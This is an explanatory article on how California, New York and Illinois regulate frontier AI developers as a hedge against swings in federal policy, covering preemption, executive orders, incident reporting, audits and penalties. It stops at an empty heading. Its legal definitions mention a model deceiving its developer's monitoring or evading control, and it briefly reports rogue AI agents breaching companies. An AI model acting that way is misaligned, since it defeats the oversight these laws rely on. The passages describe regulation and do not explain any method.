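# State AI laws as a hedge against federal policy reversal in the United States

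## How AI rules are divided between Washington and the states

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make laws about artificial intelligence (AI). Congress has passed no general statute on the safety of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Presidents have made most federal policy on these models by executive order. That policy changed direction when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025, and partly changed again during 2026. Over the same period, California, New York and Illinois passed laws for the companies that develop frontier models. Supporters hope these laws will work as a hedge, keeping some safeguards in force when the federal government withdraws its own.

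### State power and federal supremacy

States have a general power, called the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of their people, so they need no special grant of authority to regulate a new product. Congress may legislate only under the powers listed in the Constitution, but one of these, the power over commerce among the states, is wide enough to cover companies that sell AI services across the country. Congress and the states can therefore regulate the same developer at the same time. Until Congress acts, a state can usually regulate on its own, within constitutional limits such as those on burdening interstate trade and restricting speech.

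When federal and state law conflict, federal law prevails, because the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes it "the supreme Law of the Land". Lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. State attorneys general deal with it constantly, and *Preemption*, from their national association, NAAG, ranks it among the most important issues their offices litigate. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides the subject into express and implied preemption.

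Express preemption occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. In 2026, two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would do this for AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the bill would stop states for three years from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. A savings clause, which lists what survives preemption, would preserve laws of general application and laws about how companies offer and use AI after release. Many state laws do not separate development from use as neatly as the draft does, so the bill's effect on them would depend heavily on single words.

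Implied preemption needs no such text. A court infers it from the structure and purpose of a federal law. Sometimes federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for state law; the Supreme Court has found this in fields including nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. In other cases the state law conflicts with the federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. As long as Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, a company has little federal law on which to base a claim that a state AI law is impliedly preempted.

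That would change quickly if Congress legislated, perhaps by more than Congress intended. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that the preemption clause in a federal car safety statute did not expressly bar certain claims under state law, but that the statute and its regulations barred them by implication. The Congressional Research Service takes this to mean that a narrow preemption clause does not guarantee a narrow effect. States can sometimes invoke a presumption against preemption, under which courts read a federal law as displacing state law only if Congress clearly meant it to. But the Court has applied it unevenly, and in 2016 abandoned it for express preemption clauses.

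A federal rule can also be either a floor or a ceiling. States may set stricter rules than a federal floor, as they may with the federal minimum wage, but not stricter rules than a federal ceiling. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would give developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, whereas New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. The two states could keep their shorter deadlines if Congress enacted the 15-day rule as a floor, but not if it enacted the rule as a ceiling.

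### Why an executive order is not a statute

A federal statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. Repealing one requires the same steps. An executive order is the president's written instruction to federal agencies. It has legal force only to the extent that the Constitution or an existing statute authorizes it, and the next president can cancel it with a signature.

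Executive orders on AI have limits written into their text. The order that Trump signed in January 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and within the money that Congress has appropriated. It also gives nobody a right to sue the government over it. The U.S. Code, the compilation of federal statutes, shows how a statute can outlast an executive order. It still contains the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, followed by a note recording the revocation of Biden's AI order.

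A president cannot displace a state law by executive order alone. Doing so normally also requires a statute or a regulation that an agency has authority to issue. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws raises this difficulty.

### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) on October 30, 2023. Its most demanding part relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. The order's three examples were that a model could enable powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts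 to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Companies had to tell the government their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The reporting provisions did not require developers to wait for permission before releasing a model. The order is no longer in effect, but the state laws on frontier models also use the 10^26 figure.

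Biden also told the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for red-teaming, and Commerce set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST to work on testing. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public information about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

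Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he took office, January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 revocations, most of them unrelated to technology. Three days later, Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order required White House officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that conflicted with the new policy. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

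In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The duties listed in the same statement changed less than that remark suggested. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, and its priorities would include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, interpreted the change as keeping the old core mission under a new name.

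The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the plan called for examining and removing "onerous regulations" that hold back American leadership in AI. Also in July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

In 2026 the administration partly reversed course. In June Trump signed an order for voluntary government review of powerful models before release. The Congressional Research Service found that some of its tasks were similar to those in the order Trump had revoked, but that the emphasis had shifted from AI safety, such as whether a system behaves in line with human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White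 House finished the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The administration also went beyond voluntary measures, and by July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

On October 4, 2026, after meeting leaders of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, would head it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). In November the Justice Department formed its own task force to coordinate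 criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to serve as the department's link to the Super Intelligence Force (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

The testing center, meanwhile, lost some of its independence. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the center's new name but describes its duties in nearly the same words as in 2025. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later the Associated Press found that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News.

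### What ended in 2025 and what continued

The compulsory part of the 2023 policy ended when the order was revoked. The order had instructed Commerce to require reports on large training runs, model weights, red-team results and computing clusters. Trump ordered a case-by-case review of the guidance and other measures that agencies had adopted under the order, so these did not all lapse at once.

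Government testers could still examine models for dangerous capabilities if the developer agreed. The Defense Production Act and other statutes also remained in force, so a later president could try to impose similar reporting duties again. Trump told Congress in a March 2025 letter that the national emergency over cyberattacks, which Barack Obama had declared in a 2015 order that Biden's order later amended, was still in effect.

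Trump's reversal of Biden's policy removed the one element of federal AI safety policy that did not depend on a developer's consent, the standing duty to report, but it did not end that policy altogether. The 2026 shift in federal policy has not restored the duty. It also rests largely on orders and voluntary arrangements, which a future president could undo as easily as Trump undid Biden's.

### Three tests of a hedge

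In finance, a hedge is a position that limits the loss if another position loses money. Here the risk is that the federal government withdraws a safeguard, and a state law is a hedge against that only if it passes three tests.

To serve as a hedge, a state AI law has to survive the change in federal policy. It might not, because a president or Congress that opposes federal AI rules may well oppose state ones too, and a single statute could repeal the federal rules and preempt the state ones. A state can also weaken or repeal its own law.

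To serve as a hedge, a state law has to reach the same developers as the federal policy it backs up. Federal law covers the whole country, while a state's authority depends on a developer's connection to the state, such as customers or an office there. A law that bound only companies based in Illinois would do little about models built in California.

To serve as a hedge, a state law must also have a similar function to the federal safeguard that was lost. If that safeguard gave government experts access to a model before release, a state law that makes the developer publish a safety document replaces only part of it. A state reporting law may come close to replacing a federal duty to report, provided the state has people who can use the reports.

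A law can pass these tests to different degrees, and it can pass for one safeguard and fail for another.

### Three views

The dispute over state AI laws continues an old argument about American federalism. Advocates of broad preemption have long favored uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents say that states should be free to experiment, are closer to voters, and can fill gaps that federal regulators leave.

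Some argue that states should keep their own AI safeguards as insurance because federal ones have proved easy to revoke. Others argue that developers offer the same model everywhere and so should face one national rule rather than differing state requirements. Trump's December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), moves toward a national rule. A third group wants Congress to set a federal minimum that states could exceed.

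These camps disagree about facts and law as much as about principle. They disagree about how far the rules of a few states govern the whole industry. The further California's law reaches, the better it works as insurance, but the stronger the complaint that one state is legislating for the other forty-nine. They also disagree about whether Congress, the president or the courts can and will remove state laws, and whether the states will stand by those laws under pressure from industry. The hardest question to settle is whether a state government can do the work of federal oversight at all without the classified information and testing staff available to Washington.

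## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require

The three state laws on frontier models are mainly disclosure laws. They require developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risk, follow what they have written, and report serious incidents to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, came first and has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois has delayed two of its main duties until 2028.

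The three laws share much of their wording. New York aligned its RAISE Act with California's law only in a rewritten version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Earlier descriptions of the act can therefore be misleading.

### Who and what the laws cover

A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have most of the duties, but a smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It does not risk a fine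 for ignoring these duties, however, because the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited universities there.

All three laws center on the same definition of catastrophic risk: a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property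 damage. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is already public in much the same form.

Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) objected that SB 53 does not address environmental harm, disinformation or discrimination, nor the systems governments use to profile people or flag them for fraud.

### The framework and the release report

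Each large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that covers ten topics. Among other things, the developer must explain at what point it treats a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, what it does when a model reaches that point, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of models used only inside the company.

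Legislators let developers decide the content of these disclosures. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of SB 53, the bill sets no particular standards for them, and developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. New York's wording is slightly more demanding because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them.

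In all three states, a developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. For example, it would be a violation to promise to test whether every new model could help with biological weapons and then skip the test. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Illinois will not require a framework until January 1, 2028, but developers covered by California's law already need one.

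Whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Smaller developers must provide mainly basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Illinois also requires these summaries to be machine-readable. Developers can use a system card, the technical document many already publish with a new model, as the report. They may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if published, but they must describe what they removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years.

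None of this covers a model that the company uses only internally, because the laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, large developers must instead send the state a confidential summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, normally every three months. California lets a developer set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the state must agree to the change. The California Office of Emergency Services page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the portal for these summaries and for incident reports.

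### Incident reports

The three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, and it is narrower than the name suggests. It covers four situations:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
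- A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception case can arise before anyone or anything has come to harm.

California requires a developer to report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours to DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough information to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to delay the report by putting off a formal finding. Illinois also allows 72 hours from reasonable belief, but requires reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. In all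 three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws and will instead produce yearly summaries that do not name the companies. California's are due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Officials may pass the reports themselves to other parts of government, including federal agencies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposed that states share them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

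### Whistleblowers, registration and audits

California and Illinois protect "covered employees", whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

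California's law has more detail on what happens in court. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois has added good-faith reports of violations to its general Whistleblower Act, which also protects employees outside the safety team.

New York's final act has no whistleblower protection or audit requirement, as MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the state's attorney general, Letitia James, has publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development, according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

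New York and Illinois require large developers to register, but California does not. The developer files a statement giving its addresses, contacts and major owners, and pays a share of the state's cost of running the law. The statement identifies who is responsible for a model but does not describe the model. A private company must list everyone who has owned 5 percent or more of it at any time in the past five years. Registration lasts two years in New York and one in Illinois.

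Only Illinois requires annual audits. A large developer must hire an independent auditor starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer may not have a financial interest in the auditor or make payment depend on the result. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

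The audit does not cover the separate section on incident reporting. It tests compliance rather than safety, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework should pass. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the verifiers in the Obernolte–Trahan draft bill would also assess whether a developer's measures were adequate to the risk.

### Penalties and enforcement

The enacted text of California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whether or not the developer has broken the law before. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Published accounts of the penalties disagree. The United States Studies Centre, for instance, reported fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations of SB 53.

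In all three states only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York Attorney General James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). DIGIT and the Illinois emergency management agency can impose smaller penalties themselves for failure to register.

A $1 million penalty is 0.05 percent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $2 billion a year. The total could be higher if a company committed several violations, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the state laws do not clearly cap the daily penalties for a continuing violation. Even so, the largest developers could easily pay fines of this size, and the threat of a public lawsuit may worry them more.

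| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
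| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Penalty for not registering | None | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
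| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | The whole act, if the federal standard also requires audits |

New York's DIGIT can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements, such as what a developer must disclose after an incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, which the legislature would have to enact.

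### An example: stolen model weights

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue while all three laws are in force. The developer's revenue is above the $500 million threshold, so all the duties and penalties apply to it. Its reporting duties depend on whether anyone gets hurt.

If someone steals a model's weights but nobody is killed or injured as a result, the developer does not normally have to file an incident report with any of the three states, however dangerous the model is. The weights may be worth billions, but the property-damage part of the definition covers only damage caused by the model's own actions, such as a cyberattack, and here people stole the weights. The developer would probably have to report the theft if the model had helped the thieves by deceiving the developer's monitoring systems.

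California and New York could still seek penalties if the thieves got in because the developer had skipped security measures promised in its framework, and Illinois could do so from 2028. The developer also must not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. Under the California and Illinois laws, an employee on its safety team could go to the attorney general if they had good reason to think the company's conduct was creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

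Now suppose the thieves use the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient is injured. The developer learns of the injury at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027. If the injury counts as a result of the theft, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4, to report to DIGIT in New York and to both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. California's Office of Emergency Services must receive its report by March 16. Each report gives the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The deadlines run from when the developer discovers the injury, which could be months after the theft.

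If the thieves are still attacking hospitals and more patients are in imminent danger, the developer must alert an appropriate authority by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, March 2. The laws are unclear on whether this alert replaces the ordinary reports, so a careful developer would file those too. If the developer reported to nobody, the three attorneys general could together seek up to $3 million, or 0.15 percent of its annual revenue, for a first violation in each state.

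Read literally, the laws' 24-hour rule does not require a warning when thieves have a model's weights and are about to use them for the first time. The rule applies when "a critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk, and a theft becomes such an incident only after it has caused death or injury. A court might read the duty more broadly, especially in California, where SB 53 calls for a liberal interpretation.

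New York's first version of the RAISE Act avoided this gap by listing theft of model weights among the reportable incidents, according to the National Law Review. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, a federal bill, would not require actual harm either. The state laws are therefore weaker on early warning of stolen weights than the federal bill that might displace them.

### What the laws leave out

None of the three laws gives state officials the power to stop or delay a model's release on safety grounds. Developers do not need government approval or testing before they release a model, and they can publish the transparency report on the day of release. Under these laws, a developer that found a catastrophic risk in its own model could still release it if its framework allowed this and it disclosed the assessment.

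The registration requirement in New York and Illinois comes closest to a ban, because no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current filing. But the filing covers the company's identity and ownership, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The penalty sections of the three acts let attorneys general recover money and do not mention injunctions ordering a developer to withdraw a model. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would let federal and state attorneys general seek such injunctions.

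Unlike Biden's 2023 order, the state laws do not require reports on planned training runs or large computing clusters. A state may first learn about a model's dangerous capabilities from a quarterly summary or the report published with the model.

SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so a defense contract, for example, could override some of the law's requirements.

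Hochul said in September 2026 that New York could look into requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems, and Spangler reported that proposals from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, included one. Such a requirement would ensure that a company could shut a model down, and would go further than anything in the current laws. It would not by itself let the state influence which models the company releases.

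### When a federal standard can take the place of a state duty

SB 53 allows California to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may recognize a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it sets a reporting standard substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and California will treat it as meeting the state's reporting duty while it does so. The federal standard does not have to require reports to California. SB 53's requirements for the framework, the release report, the internal-use summaries and whistleblower protections still apply.

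A developer that opts to follow a recognized federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's own rules, and then breaks that standard, also violates SB 53. Because guidance documents qualify, California could in effect make a voluntary federal standard enforceable against the developers that opt for it. The statute also hedges against federal reversal on incident reporting. If the federal government withdrew the standard or weakened it so that it no longer qualified, the Office of Emergency Services would have to revoke its recognition, and the state's own reporting duty would apply again.

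New York's version is similar, but developers must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report at the same time they submit it. The state would then have its own record of incidents if a later federal administration stopped collecting the reports.

Illinois goes further by letting compliance with a recognized federal standard satisfy its entire act, but its terms are stricter. The standard must address catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and require comparable independent audits. The 15-day deadline in the Obernolte–Trahan draft would match California's, but officials in New York and Illinois would find it hard to defend that deadline as "substantially equivalent" to their 72 hours.

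## The case for state laws as insurance against federal reversal

California's fallback rule for incident reports is a small hedge against a federal policy reversal. Defenders of state AI laws make a similar argument for the laws as a whole. They say states should keep their own safeguards because the federal government has withdrawn its safeguards once and may do so again.

### The argument in its supporters' words

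In the week that Trump revoked Biden's AI order, California State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, said that protecting the public while promoting innovation was "going to have to happen at the state level" because the new administration did not believe in regulating the technology sector. Another state senator, Jerry McNerney, wanted California to "fill the void", according to the California State Senate's *A State's Issue*.

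Alex Bores, the Assembly member behind New York's RAISE Act, has made the argument more conditionally. In a radio interview, KAXE's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025), he agreed that fifty different state standards and no federal one could in theory hold back AI development. But at that point only California had a standard, and New York had one pending. Bores thought that anyone worried about a patchwork should want Congress to pass a national law, and that Congress should not fail to pass one and then "stop anyone else from taking action to protect their citizens". He and state senator Andrew Gounardes had already called the proposed ten-year moratorium "abdication" in the New York State Senate's *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*.

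None of these sponsors thinks state law is the best possible outcome. Bores made a national standard part of his campaign for Congress, which ended when Micah Lasher won the primary (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*). San Francisco voters have since elected him to Congress, and he has asked for "a real regulator" in Washington (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). Yet he also opposes broad preemption of state laws (Newsroom America, 2026, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*), so for him a good federal law would not make the state ones unnecessary.

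Groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties organization, make the legal argument. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, EPIC's director, Butler (2025), wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws and that states can advance policy "despite federal inaction". On Butler's account, state laws are weaker insurance against Congress. House bills on online safety would have blocked any state law that "relates to" their provisions, and Butler expected courts to use such wording to strike down a wide range of state rules.

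The full argument needs four premises:

- Federal policy on AI safety will keep swinging.
- States have their own elections and their own enforcers, so a change in Washington does not automatically change state policy.
- The laws of a few states are enough to bind the main developers.
- A rule already in force is easier to keep than to recreate after it has gone.

### Swings in federal policy

The record is short, but Trump's reversal in 2025 and partial return in 2026 support the premise. A federal statute would be steadier than executive orders, and the new Congress may try to write one, but it could also remove the insurance that state laws provide. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft from Senate negotiators would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. State laws would then end when federal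 safeguards began. The public might not notice the loss until years later, if a new administration stopped enforcing the federal statute and no state law remained to fall back on. How likely this is depends on whether Congress bars stricter state laws or only sets a minimum standard, and on whether it can pass either kind of bill.

### Separate elections and separate enforcers

Supporters of state power can find an early version of the premise in *Federalist 51*, one of the essays of 1787–88 that argued for the new Constitution. James Madison wrote that because the people divide power "between two distinct governments", their rights have "a double security", with each government controlling the other. Madison worried about oppression by a government with too much power, whereas the insurance argument applies his idea to a government that stops protecting people from others.

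In Federalist No. 51, Madison proposed dividing the legislature into branches with "different modes of election and different principles of action", connected as little as possible. State laws need the same kind of independence, because a state law is poor insurance if the politics that ends the federal rule also ends the state one.

Wiener and Butler both call the states laboratories, an image from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), a case about an Oklahoma law that restricted who could sell ice. *Brandeis dissent on the states as laboratories* praises a system in which one state can experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". This is a good argument for letting states regulate AI, but it differs from the insurance argument. Experiments are most informative when states try different rules whose effects stay at home, while insurance works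 best when several states keep much the same rule and it affects companies far beyond their borders. Because the three frontier laws share wording, they are fairly weak as experiments, apart from Illinois's audits, and rather better as insurance.

*Partisan Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen 2014) explains why a state would want to keep a safeguard that Washington has dropped, which Madison and Brandeis do not. Jessica Bulman-Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, argues that states resist federal policy mainly because the party out of power in Washington governs them, not because they are states. That party can enact in those states what it cannot get through Congress. In her phrase, "federalism bounds the loss of political losers", which is close to a definition of a hedge. For example, after George W. Bush restricted federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, eight states passed laws to encourage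 and fund it. Bulman-Pozen does not claim that party explains everything states do, and she allows that a reader could accept her description and still think the practice harmful.

Statistical evidence supports this account. Miras and Rouse (2021), in *Partisan Misalignment and the Counter-Partisan Response*, studied how liberal or conservative state policy became between 1974 and 2019. They found that states moved further in their governing party's direction when the opposing party had more control in Washington. The effect emerged only in the mid-1990s and was modest in Republican-controlled states but much larger in Democratic ones. Miras (2021), in *A Collection of Red States and Blue States*, also found that the extra legislative activity led to more enacted bills only in Democratic-controlled states.

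These findings support the insurance argument, since Democrats govern California, New York and Illinois, and a Republican president withdrew the federal safeguards. But they concern the general direction of state policy, and a legislature that passes many liberal laws in a year can still weaken the one that its largest employers dislike.

If party drives state resistance, state laws may also offer less protection against a president of the state's own party. California Democrats have every reason to defend an AI law against a Republican president, but might be less willing to fight a Democratic president who had dropped federal safeguards to help the industry. A president can also press states governed by the same party not to pass AI laws in the first place. In Utah, the White House helped block a child-safety bill for AI products sponsored by a Republican, Doug Fiefia, and told state senators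 that the bill was "unfixable", according to an Associated Press story summarized in Development Docket's *Trump White House helps kill Utah AI child-safety bill* (2026). The scholar Jim Gardner raises the worry more generally in an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, writing that the possibility of states objecting to national power is "merely theoretical" unless their politics is independent enough.

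Illinois is the best evidence so far that state legislators will act independently of the president. Its bill passed almost unanimously, so many Republicans voted for it six months after Trump had warned states against regulating AI. "We're pretty independent," its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). If Republican legislators in other states vote the same way, the hedge will depend less on which party holds the White House.

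States' separate enforcers matter as much as their separate elections. A president can tell a federal agency to stop enforcing a rule but cannot dismiss a state attorney general, who answers to the state's own voters. State officials have also promised to defend their laws. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) quotes Wiener responding to the December 2025 order with "we will see them in court".

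The federal government can fight back, though, and the partisan hostility that makes a Democratic state keep its law also makes a Republican administration more likely to attack it. *Agonistic Federalism*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes a "zero-sum, no-holds-barred" struggle in which states face unprecedented measures from the national government. Trump's order, which includes a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and a threat to withhold some broadband money, partly fits this description. The courts, and ultimately Congress, will determine whether such attacks can succeed.

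### A few states, and rules already in place

Gulf Today's *AI needs rules and states can't be forced to wait* (2026), an opinion article, argues that technology companies build to the strictest major state standard, often California's, and then apply it nationwide, as many did after California passed its privacy law. Many of the companies are also in California. The governor's response to Trump's order, Governor of California's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), pointed out that Google, Apple and Nvidia are based there. Disclosure laws also benefit people in other states, who can read the safety frameworks that developers publish for California. It is less clear that duties owed privately to one state's officials protect anyone elsewhere.

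Keeping a rule in place avoids the delay of recreating it. SB 53 took effect almost a year after the federal reporting duty ended, and the New York and Illinois laws will take effect almost two years after it ended. If all three laws had been in force when Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025, there would have been no gap in reporting requirements. Repealing them would also take new votes in the state legislatures, and by then the states would have staff and reporting systems, and the companies would have paid most of the cost of complying.

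But young laws may be the easiest to remove. In a study of earlier technologies, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that Congress is most likely to preempt after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply and before state regulation is "deeply entrenched". AI law in late 2026 roughly fits that description, and some of its most important duties have not yet taken effect.

Colorado is also a warning that a state can back down without losing in court, even when its governor and the president belong to different parties. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a weaker replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State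 AI Laws* (2026). The old act had not yet taken effect, so Colorado's example is little evidence of how hard it is to repeal a working law.

### A worked example

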